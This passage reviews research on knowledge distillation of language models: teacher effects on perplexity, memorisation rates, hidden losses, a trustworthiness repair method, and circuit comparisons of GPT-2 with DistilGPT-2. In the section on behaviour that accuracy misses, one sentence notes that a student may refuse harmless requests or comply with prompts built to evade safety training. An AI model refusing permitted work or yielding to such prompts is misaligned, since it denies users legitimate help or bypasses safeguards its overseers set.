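The more encouraging results come from a different setting, in which the student is a general language model and the test measures how well it predicts text. The usual score is perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

Here N is the number of tokens and P is the probability the model gives to each token that actually comes next. Lower perplexity means better predictions. A perplexity of 12 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

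Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, trained a student with 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens of educational web text. They repeated this with 24 different teachers, which had 0.7 to 8 billion parameters and had trained on 10 to 300 billion tokens. The student's loss mixed ordinary next-token prediction with matching the teacher:

L = (1 − α) L_text + α L_teacher

This α is unrelated to the one in Du's method. The control was a model the same size as the student, trained on the same text in the same order from the same random seed, but with α set to 0. Any difference between the student and the control therefore comes from the teacher's signal. In-domain perplexity was measured on unseen text from the same web collection, and out-of-distribution perplexity on 11 other collections, including court cases, computer code, news and mathematics.

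The largest out-of-distribution improvement over the control was 8.9%, with an 8-billion-parameter teacher trained on 100 billion tokens. In-domain perplexity improved by at most 4.3%. One teacher, with 0.7 billion parameters and 50 billion training tokens, made perplexity 0.3% worse in-domain but 1.6% better out-of-distribution. Since this teacher was smaller than the student and had trained on no more text, the student can't have gained simply by copying a more capable model. A teacher identical to the student except for its random seed also improved perplexity, by 1.0% in-domain and 3.5% out-of-distribution.

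These gains depend on α, the weight given to the teacher's signal. The weak teacher helped when α was 0.2, but when the student learned from that teacher alone (α = 1), its out-of-distribution perplexity was 28.5% worse than the control's. Very strong teachers also reduced the gains, but by less. Training the 8-billion-parameter teacher on 300 billion tokens instead of 100 billion improved the teacher but lowered its student's out-of-distribution gain from 8.9% to 7.2%.

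The 8.9% figure is also somewhat inflated, because Lu and Liu picked the best of six mixes separately for each type of test. When they used a single mix for all the tests, the largest out-of-distribution gain was 7.7%. The weak teacher's results did not change.

Lower perplexity on unfamiliar text is not evidence that a student model avoids shortcuts. Court cases differ from educational web pages in subject and style, but they were not written to make a particular shortcut fail. A student could get better at predicting the next word of a court judgment and still treat any two sentences with the same words as equivalent.

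### Less memorisation

A model can also do well on familiar inputs by memorising its training text, without learning anything general. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (Borkar, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by giving a model the first 50 tokens of a training example and having it generate the next 50, choosing the most likely token at each step. The example counts as memorised if the generated tokens match the original exactly.

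In the main experiment, Borkar and colleagues trained a teacher with 12 billion parameters and a control with 1.4 billion on a million passages of web text. They trained a student the same size as the control on the same passages, but to match the teacher's probabilities. All three were Pythia models. The researchers repeated the comparison with other data and with two other model families, OLMo-2 and Qwen-3. The figures are percentages of training examples that each model reproduced exactly.

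| Models and data | Teacher | Same size, no teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, web text | 0.33% | 0.17% | 0.07% |
| Pythia, Wikipedia | 1.75% | 0.21% | 0.10% |
| Pythia, synthetic text | 0.05% | 0.0091% | 0.0012% |
| OLMo-2, web text | 8.90% | 0.40% | 0.09% |
| Qwen-3, web text | 3.45% | 0.86% | 0.26% |

On a million passages, 0.17% is about 1,700 and 0.07% is about 700. The student also predicted unseen web text slightly better than the control, with a perplexity of 17.31 against 17.69. Of 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorised and the control had not, the student reproduced only 18.

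Borkar and colleagues attribute the difference to the training targets. Ordinary training rewards a model for giving the actual next token a probability of 1, even where the passage could reasonably have continued in several ways. A small model can meet that target on a difficult passage only by memorizing the passage. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities can instead stay uncertain where it can't match the teacher's confidence. An exact match requires the model's top choice to be right for 50 tokens in a row, so uncertainty at a few tokens is enough to prevent one.

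To check this, they examined 696 passages that the teacher and the control had memorised but the student had not. The control gave the correct words high probability even though its distributions over the next token were spread out, a combination they call forced memorisation. The student was about as uncertain as the control but gave the correct words lower probability. Both other models had also memorised 676 of the 706 passages that the student did memorise, and such passages tend to be repetitive and easy to compress.

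A developer who can't see the teacher's probabilities can only distil from text that the teacher writes. This gave the same overall memorisation rate of 0.07%, but the student inherited 50 passages that only the teacher had memorised, compared with 18 for the student that matched probabilities.

Low memorisation doesn't rule out shortcuts either. A model that judges every sentence pair by the words the two sentences share doesn't need to memorise any sentences, so it could do well on Borkar's test and still fail HANS.

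### Two comparisons for two questions

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the headline figures come from different comparisons. Du and colleagues' main finding compares a student with its larger teacher. Lu and Borkar compare a student with a model of the same size that trained without a teacher. If A is accuracy on some test, S the student, T the teacher and C the same-size control, then

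A(S) − A(T) = [A(S) − A(C)] + [A(C) − A(T)]

The left side is the student's shortfall against its teacher. The first bracket is the effect of distillation, provided the student and the control were otherwise trained the same way. The second is the effect of using a smaller model. Distillation can help a student that remains well behind its teacher, as long as the loss from size is larger than the gain from distillation.

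In Lu and Liu's results, the control's average perplexity on the out-of-distribution text was 15.7, and the teacher behind the 8.9% gain averaged 10.6. An 8.9% improvement over the control puts the student at roughly 14, which is still much worse than the teacher.

Du and colleagues' results can be split the same way using the six-layer model trained without a teacher. On HANS, DistilBERT's shortfall was 8.6 points. The undistilled model also lost 7.6 of these, leaving 1.0 that only DistilBERT lost. On the first symmetric FEVER set, the shortfall was 7.0 points, and the undistilled model also lost 4.2 of these, leaving 2.8. On PAWS-wiki, DistilBERT scored 1.7 points higher than the undistilled model, so its shortfall there came entirely from size.

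Du and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from these controls: that compression itself "plays a significant role" in the loss of robustness. Their averages modestly support this. The relative bias was 1.159 for DistilBERT and 1.162 for MiniLM, against 1.130 for the undistilled six-layer model and 1.155 for a model made by keeping BERT's first six layers. The differences are small, and each symmetric FEVER set has only 712 examples, so one percentage point there is about seven examples. The six-layer models may also have differed in ways other than whether they had a teacher, such as how long they trained. Size explains most of the loss on HANS and about half of it on FEVER.

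Another of their experiments better isolates the effect of a teacher. They trained MiniLM on each task twice, once on the labels alone and once mainly on the probabilities of a BERT that had already learned the task, without the softening step. The version trained with a teacher scored 53.7% on HANS and 56.5% on the first symmetric FEVER set, compared with 51.4% and 53.4% for the version trained on labels alone. Adding a teacher during task training made a model of the same size more robust, which agrees with the 2026 results.

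The right comparison depends on the decision. A company that wants to replace its large model with a cheaper student should compare the student with the teacher to see what it would lose. The same applies to anyone who hopes to rely on safety tests that developers ran only on the teacher. A developer whose product must run on a phone needs to know whether to train the small model with a teacher, and can only find out by comparing the student with a model of the same size trained without one.

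Neither comparison shows whether a student reaches its answers by an exact method or a shortcut. HANS is much better suited to testing this than perplexity is. These studies also mostly measured the models' outputs, so they don't show whether a student depends more heavily than its teacher on each internal component. Researchers can check that by ablation.

### Behaviour that accuracy does not measure

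A student can also match its teacher's accuracy and differ from it in other ways that matter to users. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, calls the opposite belief the retention assumption. If m is the main score and c some other capability, the assumption is that

m(S) ≈ m(T) implies c(S) ≈ c(T)

which doesn't follow, because training and testing constrain only what they measure. The position paper sorts evidence from earlier research into nine kinds of loss that the main score can hide.

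A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. A student can match its teacher's accuracy but be less well calibrated, which makes its confidence a less reliable guide to when it is wrong. Du and colleagues found a related problem in compressed models, which tended to be overconfident on easy examples. Bias can also worsen while average accuracy holds steady, because accuracy can fall for a particular group of people or a rare class. The student may also become less safe if it copies the style of its teacher's refusals without learning which requests to refuse. It may then turn down harmless requests or comply with prompts designed to get round its safety training.

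Wang runs no new experiments. The most striking figures come from MetaCompress, a method that tests distilled models of computer code by comparing them with their teachers on programs rewritten without changing what the programs do. It found differences in behaviour of up to 62% that accuracy scores had missed, and the students' performance fell by up to 285% more than their teachers' under adversarial attack. Both figures are maximums from one specialised field, so they show that hidden losses can be large but not how common they are.

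Wang proposes that every paper on distillation include a short Distillation Loss Statement. It would name the student's intended use, the capabilities beyond the main score that matter for that use, the difficult inputs used to test those capabilities, and any losses the researchers found, accepted or did not measure. Measuring all this costs money, and a developer who can reach the teacher only through a paid service can't observe everything. Wang replies that the effort should match the risk, and that developers can test even a closed model's behaviour. Some differences from the teacher are improvements. Wang lists Borkar's study as evidence of privacy and memorisation loss, but its students memorised less than their teachers, which most developers would welcome.

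*Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (Shubham, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) tries to correct two kinds of behaviour after distillation, truthfulness and machine ethics. The researchers measured truthfulness with questions that invite a popular mistake. For example, a model asked where fortune cookies originated should prefer San Francisco to China. Machine ethics here means whether a model prefers statements that most people would consider morally acceptable. The researchers did not measure calibration, bias between groups or refusals.

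Shubham and colleagues assume that the student is already in use and its distillation data are unavailable. They start with pairs of good and bad answers and find the change to the student's parameters θ that would make it favour the good ones. They then shrink that change in the directions that would most alter the student's other predictions:

θ_new ≈ θ − β (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L_pref(θ)

The gradient ∇L_pref comes from the answer pairs, and β sets the step size. The matrix G measures how sensitive the student's predictions are to each direction of change. The researchers estimate G from 10,000 samples of substitute text. The small constant λ keeps the calculation stable.

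They applied this to three GPT-2 students with 120 to 760 million parameters and three Qwen students with 200 million to 1.2 billion. They measured the results with a log-odds score, where lower is better, on examples held back from the repair. The ethics score improved by 5.3% to 8.6% and the truthfulness score by 1.6% to 6.1%. For example, the best ethics repair to the 760-million-parameter student took the score from −3.51 to −3.81 and raised perplexity from 16.49 to 16.71. According to the abstract, perplexity rose by under 1%, but the detailed results include increases of up to 1.56%. Most of the larger increases came from ethics repairs to the GPT-2 students, while the Qwen students' perplexity hardly changed.

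The percentages are hard to interpret, because a log-odds score has no natural zero point for measuring a percentage change. An 8.6% improvement does not mean 8.6% fewer bad answers. The researchers did not test the longer, open-ended responses that users would see, and they compared each student only with itself before and after the repair. The results show that a developer can adjust a student's preferences with little increase in perplexity, but without scores for the teachers or for undistilled models of the same size, they do not show that distillation had made those preferences worse.

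## How GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 continue a number sequence

Haskins and Adams examined the internal steps by which GPT-2 and its distilled student, DistilGPT-2, continue a short list of numbers. The student goes through the same main steps as the teacher in about half as many layers, but it depends much more on single components. They conclude that distillation can make a model less robust, both to the loss of a component and to unfamiliar inputs. Their paper dates from 2025, and a revised version appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

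### The task and the two models

*Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) introduced the task. A prompt might read "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2. Cup done in 3. Lamp done in 4. Pen done in", and the right next token is 5. The other words are there so that the model has to find the numbers before it can continue the sequence.

Each layer of GPT-2 has 12 attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. With 12 layers, GPT-2 has 156 of these components. DistilGPT-2 has 6 layers of the same design, so it has 78. Researchers number layers and heads from 0, so the last layer is layer 11 in GPT-2 and layer 5 in DistilGPT-2.

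Haskins and Adams measure performance by the logit difference between the right number and the last number in the prompt, so in the example they compare the scores for 5 and 4. Over 384 prompts, GPT-2 averaged 6.12 and DistilGPT-2 averaged 3.92. A difference of 6.12 makes the right number about 450 times as likely as the wrong one, while 3.92 makes it about 50 times as likely. Both models solve the task, but the student does so by a much smaller margin. The student is also a weaker language model in general. Its model card, Hugging Face's *DistilGPT2*, reports a perplexity of 21.1 on a standard set of Wikipedia articles, against 16.3 for GPT-2.

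### Finding the circuits

To find the circuit for this task, Haskins and Adams ablated components one at a time, using 100 prompts. They replaced each component's activations with their average over corrupted prompts, in which the numbers followed no order. They worked through the layers from last to first and then from first to last, and kept a component if ablating it reduced the logit difference by at least 20% of its original value. Then they used path patching, which replaces only the signal that one component passes to another, to find which connections between the remaining components mattered.

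They checked the circuits in two ways. With everything outside the circuit ablated, the logit difference fell by 19.0% in the teacher and 19.9% in the student, so the circuit can do most of the task alone. With only the circuit ablated, the teacher's logit difference dropped to −0.28, from 6.12, and the student's to −0.31, from 3.75, so the rest of the network can't do the task without it. (The student's starting value is 3.75 here because these are the 100 prompts, not the full 384.)

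The 20% threshold is arbitrary, but the size of the teacher's circuit doesn't depend on it much. When Haskins and Adams varied the threshold from 10% to 30%, the circuit always had between 28 and 30 components, although the share of the logit difference it could produce alone fell from 91.9% to 70.7%. The student's circuit is much smaller.

### The same steps in fewer layers

Both models first detect the numbers. In layer 4 of the teacher and layer 2 of the student, one head attends from each number to the numbers before it. Linear probes trained to predict the numbers were about 73% accurate in the teacher's layer 5 and 95% accurate in the student's layer 3, and were perfect one layer later in both. Activation patching gave weaker evidence. Restoring the clean activations for this step in a corrupted run raised the logit difference by only 0.41 in the teacher and 0.49 in the student, compared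 with full differences of 6.12 and 3.75, so repairing this step alone doesn't restore the answer.

Both models predict the next token from the last position in the prompt, so information about the numbers has to get there. A head in layer 7 moves it in the teacher, and a head in layer 3 does so in the student. In the teacher, a probe for the whole list at the last position was right 7.6% of the time in layer 5, 41.4% in layer 6 and 70.1% in layer 7. In the student, its accuracy rose from 4.7% in layer 2 to 59.9% in layer 3. The teacher therefore moves the numbers over at least two layers, while most of the transfer in the student happens in one.

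The last step is to compute the successor, the number that comes next. A head in layer 9 of the teacher and one in layer 4 of the student attend from the last position to the last number and raise the score of the number after it. Haskins and Adams translated each head's output into a ranked list of tokens, much as the logit lens does for a whole layer. The correct number was among the top five tokens for 87.4% of prompts in the teacher and 96.6% in the student, compared with 3% to 5% for an average head. The number being attended to was also in the top five 59.3% of the time for the teacher's head but only 3.6% for the student's, so the student's head is more specialised. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) matched the same two heads in a task about years.

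Probes could recover both the list of numbers and the next number from each model, so the student still passes through the main intermediate states, though it uses fewer layers. Singh and colleagues, by contrast, expect students trained on outputs alone to map the input directly to the answer.

### What the student merged and what it lost

The MLPs don't match as neatly. Haskins and Adams found the three directions in which each MLP's activations varied most, then scored how closely those directions lined up between models, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same). The MLP in the student's layer 4 scored 0.63 with the teacher's MLP in layer 9 and 0.69 with the one in layer 10. The logit lens showed the right number emerging in these same layers. Haskins and Adams conclude that one student MLP had merged the work of two teacher MLPs. This is plausible, but the student's MLP would also resemble both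 if the two teacher MLPs resembled each other.

The teacher's layer 8 MLP had no close match in the student. Its similarity to the student's MLPs in layers 3 and 4 was only 0.24 and 0.36. This MLP pushes the teacher slightly towards repeating the last number, and ablating it raised the logit difference by 0.146. Haskins and Adams suggest that distillation filtered out this unhelpful behaviour.

The student also has no counterpart for head 5 in the teacher's layer 1. Lan and colleagues called this a "similar member" head because it attends to earlier mentions of the same token, but Haskins and Adams' probes suggest it mainly encodes the previous number in the list. Removing it reduces the teacher's logit difference by 27.8%. The student solves the task without it, which may be one reason it is less confident. Haskins and Adams think the head may not matter enough across other tasks for a small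 model to keep it.

### A student that may have started with its teacher's layers

The student's starting weights may explain much of this more simply. The two heads in each of the three matching pairs have the same number: head 4 in GPT-2's layer 4 and DistilGPT-2's layer 2, head 11 in layers 7 and 3, and head 1 in layers 9 and 4. Head numbers are arbitrary labels, so if the student had been trained from random weights, the chance of all three pairs having matching numbers would be 1 in 12³, or 1 in 1,728.

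DistilGPT-2 probably did not start from random weights. Hugging Face trained it with a procedure similar to DistilBERT's, and *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) reports initialising that student with every other layer of its teacher. *A Short Study on Compressing Decoder-Based Language Models* (Li, El Mesbahi and colleagues, 2021) lists the layers as 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11. If DistilGPT-2 started from the same ones, its layers 2, 3 and 4 began as copies of the teacher's layers 4, 7 and 9, which are the layers of the matching heads.

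The same list would explain the missing components. It leaves out layer 1, which has the head with no counterpart, and layer 8, which has the MLP that favours repeating the last number. The student would then never have had these components, so distillation would not have discarded them as unimportant or unhelpful. BERT's "similar member" head is also in layer 1, and Haskins and Adams could not find a counterpart for it in DistilBERT either. They take this as a sign that students tend to drop the function, but the same layer may have been left out of both students.

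Copying can't explain all the matches between teacher and student. If the student's layer 4 began as a copy of the teacher's layer 9, its MLP went from being identical to that layer's to being slightly more similar to layer 10's. Training therefore changed it considerably, which strengthens the case for a merger. Other matches in the BERT pair also don't follow the list of copied layers, since heads from the teacher's layer 4 correspond to heads in the student's layers 0 and 1. Comparing the weights of GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 directly would show how much of the initial copy remains.

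A student that starts with the teacher's heads only has to keep them working together, which is much easier than discovering the same steps from the teacher's outputs. Stanton and colleagues' image students likewise matched their teachers much more closely when they started near the teacher's weights. The number circuit is good evidence that six layers have room for these steps, but weak evidence that a student starting from random weights would learn them by matching the teacher's outputs.

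### What each model loses when a head fails

To measure how much each model relies on a component, Haskins and Adams calculate the change in logit difference as a percentage of the model's own starting value:

change = 100 × (ablated logit difference − original logit difference) / |original logit difference|

The table gives the losses for the matching heads as percentages. The figures in brackets are the same losses in logits, calculated from the starting values of 6.12 and 3.75.

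| Step | Teacher's head | Teacher's loss | Student's head | Student's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the numbers | layer 4, head 4 | 33.2% (2.0) | layer 2, head 4 | 87.7% (3.3) |
| Move them to the last position | layer 7, head 11 | 41.6% (2.5) | layer 3, head 11 | 72.8% (2.7) |
| Compute the successor | layer 9, head 1 | 34.9% (2.1) | layer 4, head 1 | 77.6% (2.9) |

Ablating each step lowers the logit difference more in DistilGPT-2 than in GPT-2, but the gap between the models is smaller in logits than in percentages. Ablating the head that moves the numbers lowers the logit difference by 2.5 in GPT-2 and 2.7 in DistilGPT-2. The percentage drop is much larger in DistilGPT-2 mainly because its logit difference was smaller to begin with. Even after the most damaging of these ablations, DistilGPT-2's average logit difference is about 0.5, which still slightly favours the right number.

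Haskins and Adams attribute the student's greater losses to a lack of backup heads. When they patched the heads in the teacher's layer 4, head 10 also restored some of the answer, which suggests that it can partly replace head 4. In the student, the recovery came from a single head.

They also ablated every head and MLP, one at a time, in this pair and two others: BERT and DistilBERT, and Meta's 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B and its 16-layer student, Minitron. Minitron's developers removed half of Llama's layers, choosing which to keep by accuracy on a reasoning test, and then distilled the remaining model on 94 billion tokens. Each figure is the average percentage of a model's logit difference lost per ablated component, with its 95% confidence interval.

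| Pair | Teacher | Student | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, DistilGPT-2 | 3.06% (1.71–4.66) | 12.24% (6.45–18.83) | 9.18 |
| BERT, DistilBERT | 6.26% (3.42–9.57) | 16.89% (10.75–23.55) | 10.62 |
| Llama, Minitron | 0.84% (0.59–1.16) | 2.20% (1.58–2.93) | 1.36 |

The teacher and student intervals don't overlap in any of the three pairs, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. But a student with half as many components would have a higher average loss even if nothing else changed, because each component would do more of the work. DistilGPT-2's average loss is four times GPT-2's. Having half the components could account for a factor of 2, and the lower starting logit difference for a factor of about 1.6. Together these make about 3.1, which leaves a factor of 1.3 for anything specific to distillation. This calculation is rough because the effects of separate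 ablations don't simply add up, but it suggests that most of the gap comes from the student's smaller size and lower starting logit difference.

The result is similar for Llama and its distilled student, Minitron. Each layer has 33 components, made up of 32 heads and one MLP. On the number task, ablating any one of 12 of Minitron's 528 components (2.27%) reduces its logit difference by more than 10%, compared with 10 of Llama's 1,056 (0.95%). On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the counts were 10 for Minitron and 7 for Llama. The difference is clearer at a higher cutoff, with eight components in Minitron and two in Llama causing losses of at least 20%. Llama's two are the MLPs in layers 0 and 1, which are also among Minitron's eight, and ablating either one makes either model fail completely. Minitron's other six are all in its last three layers.

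The BERT results are the hardest to interpret, because neither model does the task well. On 100 prompts, BERT had a logit difference of 1.17 and DistilBERT had 0.49. On the larger set of 384, DistilBERT averaged −0.17, so it slightly favoured repeating the last number. Percentage changes in such small values are unstable, and a 100% drop from 0.49 is only about half a logit. Contrary to the trend, ablating the last MLP reduced BERT's logit difference by 76.7% and DistilBERT's by only 5.0%, although the two MLPs' activations were very similar.

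Haskins and Adams also relate the gap to the amount of compression. DistilGPT-2 has 33.9% fewer parameters than its teacher, DistilBERT 39.4% fewer and Minitron 50% fewer. They divide each gap by the share of parameters removed and report that robustness falls by between 0.27 and 2.69 percentage points for every 10% of compression. The pair with the most compression has by far the smallest gap, although they call the correlation clear. The study has only one student for each teacher, so it doesn't measure how robustness changes as the same teacher is compressed further.

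### The alignment score

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a long time, so Haskins and Adams propose a score that compares a teacher and student automatically. They first give every component an influence, which is the drop in logit difference when they ablate it, divided by the largest such drop in the same model:

I(c) = max(0, drop from ablating c) / largest drop in the model

They then match each teacher component t to the student component s whose activations are most similar, heads with heads and MLPs with MLPs. Several teacher components can have the same match. If S(t, s) is the similarity and M is the set of matched pairs, the alignment score is

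A = (1 / |M|) Σ S(t, s) · (1 − |I_T(t) − I_S(s)|)

A pair adds most to the score when its components have similar activations and are about equally important in their own models. Suppose a teacher had only three components:

| Component | Similarity | Influence in teacher | Influence of its match | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 × 1.0 = 0.90 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.80 × 0.7 = 0.56 |
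| C | 0.95 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 |

The score is the average of the contributions, about 0.77. Adding 97 more components that have no influence in either model and a similarity of 0.95 raises the score to 0.94, though the parts that do the task are no better matched than before. If A, B and C had all contributed nothing, the score would still be 0.92. In real circuits, too, most components have little effect on any one task, but the formula gives each of them the same weight as an important one.

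Dividing by the largest drop also removes the difference in robustness seen in the ablations. If the student's drop from every ablation doubled, its influences and alignment score would stay the same. A student can therefore depend far more on each component than its teacher does and still have a high alignment score.

On the number task, the GPT pair scored 0.945, the BERT pair 0.887 and the Llama pair 0.978. GPT-2 and DistilBERT, which have different architectures and are not teacher and student, scored 0.765, so even an unrelated pair can score fairly high. With 100 prompts instead of 384, the GPT pair scored 0.865, and other reasonable ways of matching components and scaling their influence gave scores between 0.81 and 0.95. The order of the three pairs never changed, so the score may be more useful for ranking students than as an absolute measure.

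Haskins and Adams tested the score by adding random noise to the student's activations. The score fell steadily to about 0.2, which shows that it responds to damage. They recommend using it to choose between students of similar accuracy, arguing that it would then mainly measure "unfaithful computational shortcuts". They have not tested it on students known to use a shortcut, but this could be done with students like those of Wu and colleagues, which have a planted cue that the teacher ignores.

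### Disabled components and new inputs

Haskins and Adams write that the student's reliance on fewer components makes it less robust to changes in its inputs. One reason to expect this is that a model with a backup head could still get the answer right if an unusual prompt caused one head to attend to the wrong token.

Redundancy and correctness on new inputs are separate properties. A network that adds eight digits in pairs, with no backup components, is correct for every list of digits when intact, but gives a wrong answer if any one addition fails. Another network could contain ten copies of a rule that adds only the first two digits. It would still work after losing any one copy, but all ten would fail on a list where the first two digits don't add up to the full total. A backup helps with a new input only if it handles that input correctly.

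For evidence about inputs, Haskins and Adams rely on *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020), in which Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues tested language models on unfamiliar data. They found that distillation can reduce robustness, as it did for DistilBERT, but also that larger BERT models did not lose less accuracy than smaller ones when the data changed. If spare components were the main protection against unfamiliar data, the larger models should have done better.

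Haskins and Adams did not test the number circuit on shifted inputs, such as longer lists or numbers that go up in twos. Their closest test replaced the digits with words, such as "four, five, six, seven". GPT-2's logit difference was 3.81, but DistilGPT-2's was −1.64, so the student assigned the last word in the prompt about five times the probability of the right one. The student's method for digits evidently did not carry over to words, although the alignment score for this task was still 0.94. This difference in behaviour is a more direct warning to someone using the student than any of the ablations. It doesn't show that reliance on single heads was the cause, because the student may never have learned the order of number words well enough.

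The study also has no undistilled model of the student's size, so it can't distinguish the effect of distillation from the effect of having six layers. Li and colleagues built such a model by copying every second layer of GPT-2, then trained it without a teacher on half of an open copy of GPT-2's training text. Its perplexity on Wikipedia articles was 45.19, almost the same as DistilGPT-2's 45.26, though DistilGPT-2 did somewhat better after both had trained further on similar articles (21.13 against 22.61). The training took 35 hours on eight processors, compared with 768 hours for DistilGPT-2.

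If ablating that model's heads caused losses as large as DistilGPT-2's, the fragility would come from size, not distillation. The comparison would not show how much of the number circuit depends on copied weights, because both models started from GPT-2's layers. Testing that would require another six-layer student, trained on GPT-2's outputs from random initial weights.

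## How the same pair handles names and years

DistilGPT-2 continues digit sequences with much the same steps as its teacher, GPT-2, but it has lost some of GPT-2's abilities. In *What Survives Distillation?*, Nabeelah Faumi and Deshan Sumanathilaka compare the two models on choosing a name and completing a year. The student does almost as well as its teacher on years, but on names it picks the wrong person more often than the right one. Faumi and Sumanathilaka conclude that a circuit survives distillation if its critical steps fit into the student's six layers, and otherwise collapses.

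### Two tasks with known circuits

The names task, indirect object identification, uses unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the office, John gave a letter to", where the next word should be "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 does this and found 26 attention heads that together find the names, discard any that appear twice, and output the one that is left. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared before. Others then stop the last group, the name movers, from attending to "John", so the name movers copy "Mary" to the output. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers, backup heads took over and the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" fell by only 5%.

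The years task, called greater-than, uses sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any ending above 32 is valid. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) found that attention heads carry the start year to the end of the prompt, and that the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 do the comparison. The heads raise the score of 32. The MLPs in layers 9 and 10 raise the scores of all later years, while the one in layer 11 favours roughly the next 50 years.

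Faumi and Sumanathilaka ran both models on 1,000 prompts for each task. They also measured perplexity on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories, and on Wikipedia articles.

| Measure | GPT-2 | DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Names, accuracy | 94.8% | 35.2% |
| Names, logit difference | 2.942 | −0.467 |
| Years, accuracy | 94.0% | 87.3% |
| Years, probability on valid endings | 0.855 | 0.750 |
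| Perplexity, TinyStories | 11.54 | 17.55 |
| Perplexity, Wikipedia | 33.02 | 49.33 |

### Worse than guessing on names

A model that chose between the two names at random would be right half the time, and an accuracy of 35.2% is too far below that to be due to chance. A logit difference of −0.467 means the wrong name is about 1.6 times as likely as the right one, while GPT-2's difference of 2.942 means the right name is about 19 times as likely as the wrong one.

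GPT-2's score varies with the prompts and the scoring. It was 79.7% in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), 99.3% in Wang and colleagues' experiments and 100% in *From Correlation to Cause* (2026). Even the lowest is more than twice the student's score.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that the student may favour names that appear more often in the prompt. The giver appears twice in each prompt and the recipient once, so this rule would always pick the giver. It might still help the student predict ordinary text, where a name that keeps coming up is often a reasonable guess for the next one. The student is right on about a third of the prompts, so at most it tends to follow the rule.

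They don't test this, but one way to do so would be to follow Wang and colleagues, who mentioned the recipient a second time by putting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the one in which John gives the object. GPT-2 then preferred "John" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%, because it tends to reject repeated names. A student that favours repeated names should instead choose "Mary" more often. The test would also help rule out the possibility that the student simply favours the most recent name. Such a student would make the same mistakes on the standard prompts, where "John" is the last name before the blank, but the extra sentence shouldn't help it because "John" still comes last.

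### Years in fewer layers

On years, Faumi and Sumanathilaka report that the student recovers 87.7% of the teacher's performance (0.750 divided by 0.855). That figure overstates how much the student retains, because even a model that ignores the start year puts some probability on valid endings. If the start years are spread evenly from 02 to 98, the range Hanna and colleagues used, a model that gave all 100 endings equal probability would average 0.49. Measured from that baseline, the student keeps about 71% of the teacher's advantage.

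A model could even get a perfect score by always answering 99. Hanna and colleagues guarded against this with a second measure, cutoff sharpness, the probability of the year just after the start year minus the probability of the year just before it. Faumi and Sumanathilaka don't report cutoff sharpness, but their activation patching shows that the student uses the start year. They corrupted the prompts and then restored one early head at a time. Two heads each recovered about half of the lost probability in the student (52% and 47%), compared with 61% and 56% in GPT-2.

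They also compared attention patterns and found that head 1 in the student's layer 4 attends much like head 1 in GPT-2's layer 9, with an average correlation of 0.945. Faumi and Sumanathilaka call the GPT-2 head the "comparison head", but according to Hanna and colleagues it only carries the start year to the MLPs, which do the comparing. The match therefore shows that the student still retrieves the start year. The student's MLPs in layers 4 and 5 are among the largest contributors to its answer, so the comparison probably happens there, but nobody has checked this by patching them. Faumi and Sumanathilaka acknowledge that they have not verified the full chain from start year to answer.

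The same two heads compute the next number in the digit task, and the student's head probably began as a copy of the teacher's. *What Survives Distillation?* says that DistilGPT-2 started from every other layer of GPT-2. It calls the match "active remapping", but a head that started as a copy and stayed similar would not need remapping.

The teacher's circuit isn't an exact method for comparing years either. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 predicts a later year, although the answer should be an earlier one. Hanna and colleagues found that it uses the same circuit for this prompt as for the original ones. The circuit also works on some other prompts, such as a price range from $1732 to a higher price. They place the mechanism somewhere between memorisation and general mathematical ability. Faumi and Sumanathilaka tested the student only on the "lasted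 from" template, so it isn't clear whether the student shares the teacher's error or its success on prices.

### Heads with no place in a six-layer model

DistilGPT-2 has no layers 6 to 11, so Faumi and Sumanathilaka treat every GPT-2 head in those layers as missing from the student. Those layers contain 19 of the 26 heads they list for the names task. The other seven only help to detect the repeated name. When they patched the student heads with the same layer and head numbers as those seven, the right answer hardly recovered.

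But the layer numbers may be misleading. If the student started from GPT-2's layers 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11, as its digit circuit suggests, its layer 4 came from GPT-2's layer 9. The patching would then have tested mostly the wrong heads. The table counts the heads under each assumption, using Faumi and Sumanathilaka's grouping, which differs slightly from Wang and colleagues'.

| Type of head | In GPT-2 | In layers 0–5 | In layers 0, 2, 4, 7, 9, 11 |
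|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the repeated name (previous-token, duplicate-token, induction) | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| Steer attention away from it (S-inhibition) | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Copy the remaining name (name movers) | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Take over if name movers fail (backups) | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Push against the copied name (negative name movers) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 26 | 7 | 15 |

Faumi and Sumanathilaka's own CKA results support matching layers by relative depth. The student's last layer scored 0.79 against GPT-2's last layer but only 0.31 against GPT-2's layer 5.

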